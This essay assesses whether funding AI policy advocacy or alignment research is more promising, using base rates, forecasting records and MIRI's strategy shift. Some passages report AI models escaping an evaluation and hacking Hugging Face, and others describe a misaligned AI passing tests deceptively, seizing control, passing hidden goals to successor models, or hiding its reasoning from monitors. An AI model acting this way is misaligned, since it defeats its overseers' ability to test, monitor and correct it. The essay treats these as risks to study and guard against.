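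Most of the leading American developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing the code doesn't show that a company has changed its behaviour. The European Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge the act. A funder could learn much more from the first time the Commission asks a company to change how it tests a model, because the company will have to either comply or contest the request.

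### What developers changed, and why

The most serious test of these policies came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months and the European duties for almost a year, but neither prevented the hack. The laws might still have prevented other incidents that nobody heard about. SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack either, because it was mainly aimed at harms of at least $500 million.

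OpenAI did change its behaviour afterwards. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes the company as saying that it responded to the hack by strengthening the safeguards on its research systems, reviewing what its models had been doing and notifying the organisations they had affected. Pressure from regulators may have contributed, but the embarrassment alone would have given the company a strong reason to act.

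California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta called the hack one of 80 known incidents and accused the company of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has faced the same problem. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments.

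That would be a direct change in dangerous behaviour, and it could reduce the risk more than another published policy would. But the reported claims are for public nuisance and for breaking California's general law against unfair business practices, and both kinds of claim existed long before anyone gave a grant for AI advocacy. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies likewise uses its existing powers to protect consumers. If these cases succeed, advocates for AI laws will deserve only a small part of the credit, perhaps for helping officials understand the danger.

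Another change came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. No law required these commitments, and the companies could withdraw them at any time. Advocates may have helped create the public pressure, but so did the hack and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

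So there is fairly good evidence that developers changed their conduct in 2026, and rather little that the new AI laws were the reason.

### Six weeks that gain two or three days

A measure that clearly changes what a company does may still have a much smaller effect than it seems. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No government had asked for the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

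The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 6% of the 42 days in the announcement. Lifland wrote that the model probably underestimated the effect slightly. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic's staff can continue their other research during the six weeks and use any better methods they find once training starts, which makes up most of the lost time.

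Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If the company kept this up, it would slow progress more than the previous measure, because AI does a growing share of AI research. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
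| A 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all office work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer waits assume that Anthropic applies these waits, or the law requires them, throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. Lifland says the estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are highly uncertain. They come from a model of events that have never happened, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. The comparison between the measures is more useful because it depends less on when AI reaches any particular level.

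The delay may also do more good than the estimate implies, because the model of delays leaves out two possible benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its AI model, that could matter far more than three days. The company is also moving many researchers from improving its models to making them safe, according to a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

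On this estimate, a six-week pause before one training run would give the world less than half a week of extra time, even though the legislator who required it would get good headlines and campaigners would probably report a major victory. Somebody should therefore do this kind of calculation before a campaign chooses what to ask for.

### Were there good measures to ask for?

In 2022 Bergal thought there were few good, concrete AI policies to ask governments for, and Hilton replied with a database of more than 250 proposals for reducing extreme risks. Even if only 2% of them were good, that would be five, more than the Long-Term Future Fund could have paid anyone to campaign for. But Bergal was judging the applications the fund had received, and a few good ideas in a database don't help if applicants propose something else.

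Three states and the European Union have since adopted specific rules for the most powerful AI models. This answers the weaker version of Bergal's claim, because it shows that governments would accept some concrete measures. It's still unclear whether those measures were good, because there's hardly any evidence that they have reduced the risk.

Experts now agree on more than they did in 2022. Amodei's November essay proposed that companies assess the risks of each new frontier model, undergo mandatory outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three and agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models. They agree on this much even though Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and Amodei thinks a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. To slow AI down, Amodei wants to block models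 that become too capable before their safety catches up, while Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of the AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. It asks only for preparation, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now could sign it. The letter says that the world still lacks the tools to control the pace, which lends some support to Bergal's old worry.

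Experts largely agreed in 2021 that faster vaccines and better protective equipment would help in a pandemic, but Congress still didn't fund them, and more policy research wouldn't have changed that. In AI policy, research and advocacy helped each other. In California, Wiener's failed bill led Newsom to ask for the experts' report, and Wiener then drew on the report for a bill that Newsom signed.

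## Whether plans with distant goals usually fail

In the 2022 exchange, Linch remarked that most long-term plans of any kind will fail. A few weeks later, the pseudonymous writer ColdButtonIssues posted *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* (2022) on the same forum. The writer accepted in theory the longtermist view that future people matter as much as present ones and that helping them should be a priority. But the writer argued that people who aimed at the distant future have mostly failed, and that a new movement with the same aim will probably fail too.

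### Four cases from history

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, on the condition that they wait 200 years to spend all of it. Boston's share grew to about $5 million and Philadelphia's to about $2 million, and most of the money went to a private college. ColdButtonIssues considered this trivial compared with Franklin's other work, and suggested that he might have helped the future more by throwing another party as ambassador to France, because a stronger friendship between the two countries would have mattered more than a college.

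Perpetual foundations spend so little each year that their money never runs out. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations helped pay for the Green Revolution, but both were fairly young at the time. The Ford Foundation later moved so far to the left of what its founders wanted that members of the Ford family distanced themselves from it.

Communist revolutionaries accepted enormous suffering for the sake of a future classless society. The essay calls the result a total failure that plausibly killed nearly 100 million people. Its one exception to the failure of plans with distant goals is religion, because several religions have shaped people's values for centuries. But religions offer a community and the hope of an afterlife, which longtermism mostly lacks.

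ColdButtonIssues concluded that the people who did the most for their descendants were trying to help their peers, their children or perhaps their grandchildren. ColdButtonIssues therefore argued that we should get humanity through the next few generations and leave the rest to those who come later.

This advice allows for more policy work than it seems to. The essay accepts that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons threaten people alive now, which is reason enough to work on them. A campaign to make DNA suppliers check their orders next year fits the advice quite well, unlike a trust fund for the year 2226.

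### What other people replied

Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, agreed that people with nearer goals have produced nearly all the progress so far. But they have also put in nearly all the effort, so their lead is no surprise. A funder needs to know how much good each approach does for a given amount of effort, so it isn't fair to compare the good done by Franklin's £2,000 bequest with the good done by everything else he did.

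Another commenter offered some successes. Lincoln reportedly wanted to abolish slavery permanently for the sake of "unborn millions" as well as the people then in bondage. The American constitution mentions posterity in its first sentence and has lasted more than two centuries. Kennedy appealed to future generations when he sought limits on nuclear testing. Countries have since almost stopped such tests, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though that may be partly luck.

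The same commenter admitted that neither list could establish a base rate, because nobody had looked for a representative sample. This is the essay's most serious problem. People remember spectacular disasters and triumphs and forget the many plans that achieved a little. A fairer study would start with records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as every will in Philadelphia from the 1790s that set a goal at least fifty years ahead. ColdButtonIssues suggested scoring party manifestos for their attention to the distant future and then checking how the parties did in office, but wasn't sure this would work.

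A researcher would also have to decide which motives count. ColdButtonIssues wanted to include only people who explicitly acted for far-off generations. That excludes most abolitionists, who mainly wanted to free people who were alive, and most people who work on pandemics, who also want to survive one themselves. A definition this strict removes many successes from the record, along with most of the grants a funder would want to judge by it.

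Wiblin doubted that communism belonged on the list. Most communists expected a better society within a generation or two, as did people who campaigned to extend the vote. Someone else replied that communists also had a theory of where history was going, which gave the far future a larger role in their thinking.

One reader pointed out that Franklin tried to improve the future, while work on AI and pandemics is meant to ensure that there is a future. To choose a useful gift for the Bostonians of 1990, Franklin had to guess what they would need. Someone who prevents a deadly pandemic in 2035 doesn't need to know what people will want in 2235. They still have to identify the right danger and find a measure that reduces it, which is hard even over five years.

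In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Vaden Masrani gives a more general reason for doubting plans with distant goals. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that the course of history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can know in advance what they will discover. Popper thought communists were trapped by their belief that they knew where history would end, because it then seemed their duty to help it get there, no matter how much this harmed people in the present.

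Popper's argument allows conditional predictions, such as that a virus will be harder to buy if suppliers check their orders. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, noted that scientists make useful climate forecasts for 2100, and thought that forecasting AI was harder but not a different kind of task. Masrani answered that climate forecasts are based on physical laws, while AI forecasts are based on trends, which can stop. Neither Popper's argument nor Masrani's answer shows that plans for the next few years are hopeless. But the longer a plan takes, the more discoveries can upset it, so Popper's argument gives funders a good reason to prefer plans that produce results soon.

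Wiblin also defended perpetual foundations, arguing that people who recommend them already expect at least 90%, and perhaps 99%, of them to achieve next to nothing, but think that a rare success could make up for all the failures. Another commenter found this suspiciously convenient. Investors can name start-ups whose returns covered many bad investments, but nobody in the discussion had named a perpetual foundation that made up for the failures of others. Anybody who treats each new failure as expected should be able to say how many failures would change their mind.

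### One campaign, three base rates

Suppose a charity campaigns for a federal law requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders. A funder who wants an outside view has to choose among several reference classes that fit.

| What the funder compares the campaign with | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Lobbying campaigns in Washington, followed for about four years | About 40% |
| Energy proposals in Congress, 2007–2008 | 8.4% |
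| Franklin's bequest, perpetual foundations and communist revolutions | None of 3, according to the essay |

A funder who insists on at least a one-in-ten chance of success would keep the campaign if they used the first class and reject it if they used either of the others. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and statistics alone can't determine which class to use.

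Engineers have the same problem. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final costs of 11,011 projects with the estimates their sponsors had when they decided to build. The average overrun, adjusted for inflation, was 1% for solar farms, 15% for roads, 120% for nuclear power stations and 233% for nuclear waste stores.

Planners can use cost overruns on earlier roads to estimate the cost of a new one, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), fusion planners use overrun figures from conventional nuclear plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport schemes instead. A plant estimated at $10 billion would cost $22 billion with the average overrun for nuclear power, $16 billion with the average for aerospace and about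 $14 billion with the average for railways.

A good reference class resembles the plan being judged in the features that cause success or failure. Whether a bill passes depends on things like organised opposition and the views of the committee chair. A legislator is unlikely to vote differently because the bill's supporters also care about the year 2500. The third class in the table is therefore a poor guide to whether the DNA law would pass. It's a slightly better guide to whether the law would still be useful in a century, but few funders need the law to stay useful for that long.

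It's also possible to be too picky about which past efforts count as comparable. One reader of the essay argued that effective altruists understand causes so much better than earlier movements did that no outside view applies to them. In the Project Management Institute's interview *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), the Oxford researcher Alexander Budzier calls this kind of thinking the uniqueness trap. He says the biggest warning sign that a project's costs will get out of control is that the people involved start calling it unique. That may simply be because unusual projects are harder. But Congress can ignore a movement's bill however well the movement forecasts, so the record of earlier bills is still relevant.

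### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts don't affect each other. The chance that n attempts all fail is:

> (1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually treat such a run as good evidence against any success rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a highest plausible rate of about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut overestimates the rate for very short runs, so the table uses the full formula.

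| Failures without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The essay's only three examples outside religion are failures, and three failures prove very little. Even 30 failures in a row are consistent with a 10% success rate, and it takes about 300 to rule out 1%. If one perpetual foundation in a hundred succeeds spectacularly, there is still about a 13% chance that 200 in a row would fail. History will probably never provide enough cases to refute someone who believes in that 1% rate, but this also means they have hardly any evidence for it.

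The most likely success rate is lower than the highest plausible one. Suppose a funder initially thinks that success rates of 10% and 1% are equally likely. Thirty failures in a row would happen 4% of the time at the higher rate and 74% at the lower one, so after seeing thirty failures, the funder should be about 95% sure that the lower rate is correct.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and the list is complete. If 30 campaigns failed because the same hostile party controlled Congress, they should count as closer to one failure than to 30. One forgotten success among the 30 would raise the highest plausible success rate from about 10% to about 15%. Successes are easy to miss in policy work because many grantees ask for secrecy.

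A run of failures is more convincing if somebody can explain it. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) has cost data on 21 Games, all of which went over budget. Those overruns alone would be consistent with a chance as high as 13% that a host keeps to its budget. But a host can't postpone the opening ceremony or drop the swimming, so when something goes wrong it has to spend more. It has also promised in advance to cover any overrun. Given these constraints, we can reasonably put the next host's chance far below 13%.

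ColdButtonIssues gave one explanation of this kind, which is that the people of 2200 can't complain today about a charity that is failing them, as people with malaria can about a useless malaria charity. This is a weakness of work with distant benefits, but it matters less for a policy campaign, whose donors can at least see whether the law passed.

### Plans with many steps

If each of the five steps from a grant to a lower risk has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 33%. With ten such steps, it falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%. This is a common reason for dismissing long plans, and a good one when every step is necessary and a failed step can't be retried.

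Planners can often get past a step another way. If the Senate won't pass a rule on DNA orders, the agencies that pay for research might impose one on the laboratories they fund. Suppose each of the ten steps has an independent backup that also works 80% of the time. Each step then has a 96% chance of success, and the whole plan has a 66% chance instead of 11%. A backup for only one step would raise the plan's chance to just 13%, so a planner needs backups for nearly every step.

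People can also try again after a step fails, as advocates in California did when they followed a vetoed AI bill with a weaker one that became law. Some planners expect to make corrections from the start. Britain's Environment Agency, for example, has a flood plan for the Thames that runs to 2100 and can be adjusted as the risk changes. A campaign to prevent a disaster next year has no time to correct failed steps.

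Multiplying 80% by itself ten times is also misleading if the figure is an average over very different groups. Suppose half of all groups have a 95% chance at each step and the other half have 65%. The average is still 80%, but 60% of the good groups would complete all ten steps, compared with about 1% of the bad ones. Overall, 31% of the groups would succeed, nearly three times as many as the simple calculation gives. Funders therefore have a good reason to see which groups get through the first few steps before paying for the rest.

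Finally, the estimated chance that a plan succeeds depends on how finely someone divides it into steps. Making breakfast has dozens of steps, and anyone who gave each an 80% chance would wrongly conclude that they would almost certainly fail. Planners tend to leave out steps they haven't thought of, which makes their estimates too high.

Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) estimated that one very large project in a thousand keeps to its budget, finishes on time and delivers the promised benefits. About one in ten met each target, and Flyvbjerg multiplied the three rates. The result is probably too low, because the successes tend to go together: delays cost money, and bad managers miss more than one target. Counting the projects that met all three targets avoids this problem. Budzier later did so and found about one in 200 among more than 22,000 projects,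 but his database isn't limited to very large projects, so the comparison doesn't show how far off the multiplication was.

### Forecasts of the next 25 years

Planning for a distant goal requires long-range forecasts, and a few researchers have tested their accuracy. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, used predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of changes to national borders over the same periods.

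Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than well-educated generalists on the nuclear questions. When the specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on the border questions. The error grew with time on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

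But the forecasters did better on both subjects than a method that gave every case the same probability, even though the researchers had used hindsight to set that probability. This is decent evidence that people can foresee some things 25 years ahead.

It is also a small and fairly easy test, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. They chose subjects that change slowly, so "no" was usually the right answer, and 65% of the forecasts were zero. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The base rate over 25 years was 12%, but it would have been about 1% if the list had included all 200 or so countries instead of leaving out ones like Iceland.

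The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer. An event with a 5% chance each year has a 64% chance of happening at least once in 20 years, if the years are independent. A funder who makes the same mistake might give up too early on a long campaign. But the years may well not be independent, since a Congress that has ignored a bill for ten years probably has a lasting reason.

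Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a larger record of long-range forecasts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much from the old ones. Some forecasters were precise. One predicted in 1980 that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But another predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can say whether this came true without deciding what counts as reliable. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with, which matters because some correct predictions, such as that the population will grow, deserve little credit.

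Muehlhauser thought a funder's own forecasts might be less accurate than those in Tetlock's earlier research. Grantmakers write them quickly while filling in a form, often about events with no clear base rate. On the other hand, many of Open Philanthropy's staff had practised forecasting and knew Tetlock's findings.

An excellent forecaster may still choose grants badly. Someone in 1997 could have been quite sure that North Korea would build a nuclear bomb without having any idea how to stop it. The specialists Tetlock studied predicted events they had no power over, but a funder has to predict a grant's counterfactual impact, which nobody can check directly even afterwards.

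### How large projects turn out

Large projects are a closer comparison in one way, because their sponsors are trying to make something happen. Their record looks very poor. Of the 22,000 projects in Budzier's figures, 50% kept to their budget, 8% kept to both budget and schedule, and only 0.5% did both and delivered the promised benefits.

But those projects count as failures because they didn't deliver what was promised, and they may still have been worthwhile. PMI also surveyed more than 5,800 people who work on projects or have a stake in them. They considered a project successful if its value exceeded the effort and expense, and by that definition half succeeded, 37% partly succeeded and 13% failed. People may overrate their own projects, so half is probably too high. Even so, most of the gap between 0.5% and 50% must come from the different definitions of success.

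Budzier's example is the Sydney Opera House, which was extremely late and over budget but is now one of the most famous buildings in the world. He also describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. It started on time and won awards, but a new chief executive scrapped it 15 months later because it didn't suit the business. A policy campaign can fail in the same way if the law it wins is useless.

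The timing of an evaluation also matters. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) cites researchers who think that critics of very large projects assess the benefits too soon. This is a reasonable point about railways, which people may use for a century, but the manager of a bad project would also ask for more time.

These figures don't directly give the success rate of philanthropic plans. Average times from the decision to build ranged from one to 14 years across project types, so most of the projects had fairly near goals. Their sponsors already had the authority to build, while an advocate has to persuade people who can refuse. A small shortfall can also defeat an advocate entirely, since a bill that falls one vote short doesn't become law, whereas a road that costs 15% more than planned still gets built. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also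 had to rely on organisations that kept good records, which probably manage their projects better than most.

One theory is that projects go better when they repeat the same task many times. Builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times, so they learn quickly and one bad panel does little harm, whereas a nuclear waste store is usually the only one of its kind. If the same is true of policy, a funder should expect more from a measure that one state has tested and others can copy than from a single global treaty. Nobody has measured whether it is true of policy, and states that copy a law will also copy its mistakes.

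## Whether the record of failed long-term plans counts against alignment research

In the 2022 thread under weeatquince's post, Linch defended policy work by pointing out that most long-term plans fail, including alignment research. Linch worried that readers would think Habryka's pessimism applied only to policy. Linch also worried that Habryka was implying a higher bar for policy grants than the fund's managers used.

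Habryka agreed about both fields, but still expected more success and less damage from alignment research.

Habryka asked applicants in both fields why they would succeed where others hadn't, but asked researchers more optimistically and could fill in some of their missing reasoning. This makes the two fields harder to compare fairly, because an evaluator who knows alignment can fill gaps in a researcher's answer but not in a lobbyist's. The lobbyist may then look worse even if both plans are equally good.

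Hilton largely agreed, and expected most current efforts to reduce AI risk to fail. Hilton put the most weight on technical research, but called even that highly uncertain.

A funder who expects most projects to fail still needs a way to choose between them. If 3% of alignment projects and 1% of policy projects succeed, nearly all projects of both kinds fail, but an alignment project is three times as likely to succeed.

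### Doubts that apply to both

Some researchers expect to solve alignment by improving the methods companies already use, while others think the field needs new basic theory. *Have we already lost?* (2026, second of three posts) reports that the most ambitious research programmes of 2024 have largely not succeeded. One of them tried to work out how neural networks compute their answers.

Alignment researchers may also get only one real test of a solution. Engineers can load a bridge with lorries before the public uses it, and can learn from a bridge that collapses. But a very capable AI with the wrong goals could behave well in every test in order to be released. If it then took control, nobody could correct the mistake.

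In a public exchange in late 2025, an optimist replied that AI improves gradually, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. An alignment researcher at Anthropic agreed that no single new model was likely to be able to take over the world, but argued that companies will probably use each model to help design the next one, and a misaligned model could secretly pass its own goals on to its successor. Developers could then lose their chance to fix the problem and not notice.

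Research also does no good until developers use it. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) complains that companies ignore some alignment problems they could address without slowing down much, and points out that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause development under certain conditions. One careful company may not be enough. If five developers each have a 90% chance of adopting a necessary safety method, and they decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is 59%.

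Companies have a commercial reason to adopt some alignment research, since a model that deletes customers' files will lose customers. That gives alignment research an advantage over many policy proposals, which cost companies money. But this incentive helps least with the worst failures, which customers may not see until it's too late.

### Why MIRI turned from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has gone further than most in treating alignment research as a failed plan. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it worked mainly on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it began a new programme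 that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI explained that it had made policy and public communication a higher priority than research, partly because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. In a 2023 poll, most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. For example, the majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking guests for their probability of doom.

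MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the halt should last until the world finds a realistic way forward. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a full schedule of interviews and six new papers from its technical governance team.

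MIRI's change of mind is good evidence against its own research programmes, since people rarely give up long-standing work lightly, but it is weaker evidence against the whole field. One critic of the new strategy estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The critic compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein showed that it was unnecessary.

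MIRI's experience doesn't show that policy is likely to work, either. The institute thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, though it thought every other plan it knew of had even worse odds. A worldwide halt is also far harder to achieve than most policies a funder might support.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart thought that research was the institute's greater strength in the long run, and that persuading decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has halted frontier AI, although several have passed weaker laws. Companies have also weakened their voluntary promises, so efforts to persuade them have had disappointments too.

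### Dickens's case for policy

Michael Dickens, who built the model of letters to Congress, also prefers policy to alignment research. In 2024 Dickens was 80% confident that policy was more promising, though Dickens had earlier been more pessimistic about it than about research. Dickens thought that alignment researchers were unlikely to finish in time, and that public support for California's vetoed AI bill showed some political will for regulation.

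Dickens's model from that year treats a donation to alignment research like a vote, which matters only if it changes the result. The median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend only $1 billion on it, but both could be far off. If the cost and the spending each follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of multiples) with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the chance that spending covers the cost is about 8%, so a donation still has some chance of making the difference.

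With Dickens's inputs, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. The ratio rose above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, but research was the better choice if there was a nearly even chance of solving alignment without government help. Dickens admitted to choosing policy before building the model and called its inputs very rough, so the threefold advantage is weak evidence for policy. The model is more useful for showing what one would have to believe to prefer research.

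A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens still preferred policy but didn't expect it to work. Dickens doubted that a pause, milder rules or alignment research would prevent extinction, and thought that if humanity survived, it would be by luck. Dickens called campaigning for a pause the "least-bad plan", but had no strong argument for ranking it first.

Dickens also argues that policy is more neglected, which is a reason to fund it even if it isn't more likely to work. Dickens's report for Rethink Priorities looked at 77 organisations and found that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. If research gets $100 million a year and advocacy gets $4 million, another $1 million adds 1% to research but 25% to advocacy. The extra money helps only if there are good advocates to hire. Large political donations have also made advocacy less neglected since the report.

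In the 2026 essay, Dickens compares alignment unfavourably with other hard problems, but doesn't rank policy above research. Cryptographers typically spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it, whereas AI companies get more than 100 times as much money for making AI capable as for making it safe. Dickens guesses that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have about an 80% chance of causing human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Many alignment researchers would put the chance much lower, but the complaint about companies' low safety spending doesn't depend on that number.

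### Faster feedback and no vote to win

A researcher who thinks a new training method will make a model lie less can often test it within weeks by training one small model with the new method and another with the old, then comparing the two. This measures the method's effect directly, whereas a funder of advocacy usually has to guess what would have happened without the campaign.

Research results also accumulate. A method that one team publishes can help other teams for years, even if the first team loses its funding. A company that likes the method can start using it right away, without anyone having to win a vote first.

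Some evidence suggests that these advantages matter. The third post in the series, *Have we already lost?* (2026), reports that fairly improvised alignment methods have kept working on more capable models than some people expected. The optimist in the 2025 exchange pointed to an experiment in which people and weaker AI systems successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model.

The main reply is that quick experiments may measure the wrong thing. Someone can measure in a week whether a method makes a small model lie less, but not whether the same method will work on a model that can tell when people are testing it. A commenter on the second post said that most of the interesting or worrying behaviour doesn't appear in small models. Outside researchers may also repeat work that the big companies have done but not published.

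Results can also stop being useful when the technology changes. For example, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception is an easy way to monitor it, but a future model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A campaigner who spends ten years getting to know legislators faces a similar problem when those legislators lose their seats.

Alignment research has an advantage over policy work when a small, quick experiment closely resembles the problem that matters, but that advantage is much smaller when nobody can test the method until superintelligence exists. A funder can ask an alignment applicant which result would show within a year that the project was failing. Many policy applicants would struggle to name one, and so would some alignment theorists.

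Habryka's other reason was that bad alignment research does less damage. This is plausible for work that fails, since a useless paper mostly wastes its authors' time, while an incompetent lobbyist can alienate officials that other groups need. But research that succeeds can also do harm. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable. For example, they helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which made ChatGPT much more useful.

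It's hard to say how much of that progress would have happened anyway. One commenter on Ngo's series suggested that advancing AI was much easier than aligning it. If so, there may have been no better path. But Ngo's argument should make funders less confident that research is the safer choice. Bergal noticed the same problem in policy, where the projects most likely to pass a harmful law are those that are unusually good at getting things done.

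### What three other fields would predict

An outside view of alignment research should start with the track record of other research, not that of perpetual foundations or revolutions, though the record varies greatly between kinds of research.

| Past work | What happened | What it suggests about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Seven famous mathematical problems, listed in 2000 | Mathematicians had solved one by the end of 2025 | A complete solution could take many decades |
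| Airline safety | The risk of death per flight fell about fortyfold in 50 years | Engineers can make steady progress if they can learn from failures |
| Drugs that enter human trials | About one in ten wins approval | Most methods will fail, but a few may work |

The mathematical record implies about a 6% chance per decade of solving any one of the problems. But a committee chose them partly because so many people had already failed to solve them. Alignment researchers may also not need anything as complete as a proof. A method that keeps a particular kind of AI under control for five years could be enough if researchers used those years to find a better method.

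Airline safety is a more hopeful comparison, but investigators learned much of what they know from crashes. If an alignment failure could kill everyone, developers can't learn from the worst failures in the same way. They can still learn from smaller failures, provided these have the same causes as the large ones.

Drug development is probably the closest match to current experimental alignment work. Researchers in both fields start with something that works in a simpler setting, such as a mouse or a small model, and often find that it fails in the setting that matters. But drug development can succeed even if most drugs fail. If 20 methods each have an independent 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. If there is also a 50% chance that all 20 fail because they share a mistaken assumption, this falls to 44%. Funders should therefore support approaches that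 rest on different assumptions, as MIRI's critic also wanted.

Alignment also lacks an equivalent of drug approval. In most countries a drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator accepts its evidence, but hardly any government requires comparable evidence before a company releases an AI model.

Another approach is to compare alignment with past projects by the amount of work involved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that alignment will take more person-years than the steam engine did, but probably fewer than the Apollo programme. It also estimates that the work is about 10% to 20% done and doesn't look on track to finish in time. The percentage is mostly a guess, since nobody knows what the finished work looks like.

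Even people close to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped achieve it two years later. So the present confusion in alignment is weaker evidence that a breakthrough is far away than it seems. But most confused fields don't have a breakthrough two years later, and people remember the ones that did.

### When AI does the research

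All of these rates come from a time when people did the research. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026, although a forecaster using the mathematical record at the end of 2025 would have given it less than a 1% chance of being proved in the following year.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. If it can work through ideas that would have taken people decades, the old success rates may be far too low an estimate for alignment research.

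But AI may help alignment research less than it helps capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Test scores usually show whether a model has become more capable, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but it is much harder to check a claim that a future model will stay honest. In notes on which research AI speeds up, David Demitri Africa cites another researcher's view that theory will gain less than experimental work. An AI can make up for weak intuition by running a huge number of experiments, but it's hard to verify that a theory has simplified a problem in the right way.

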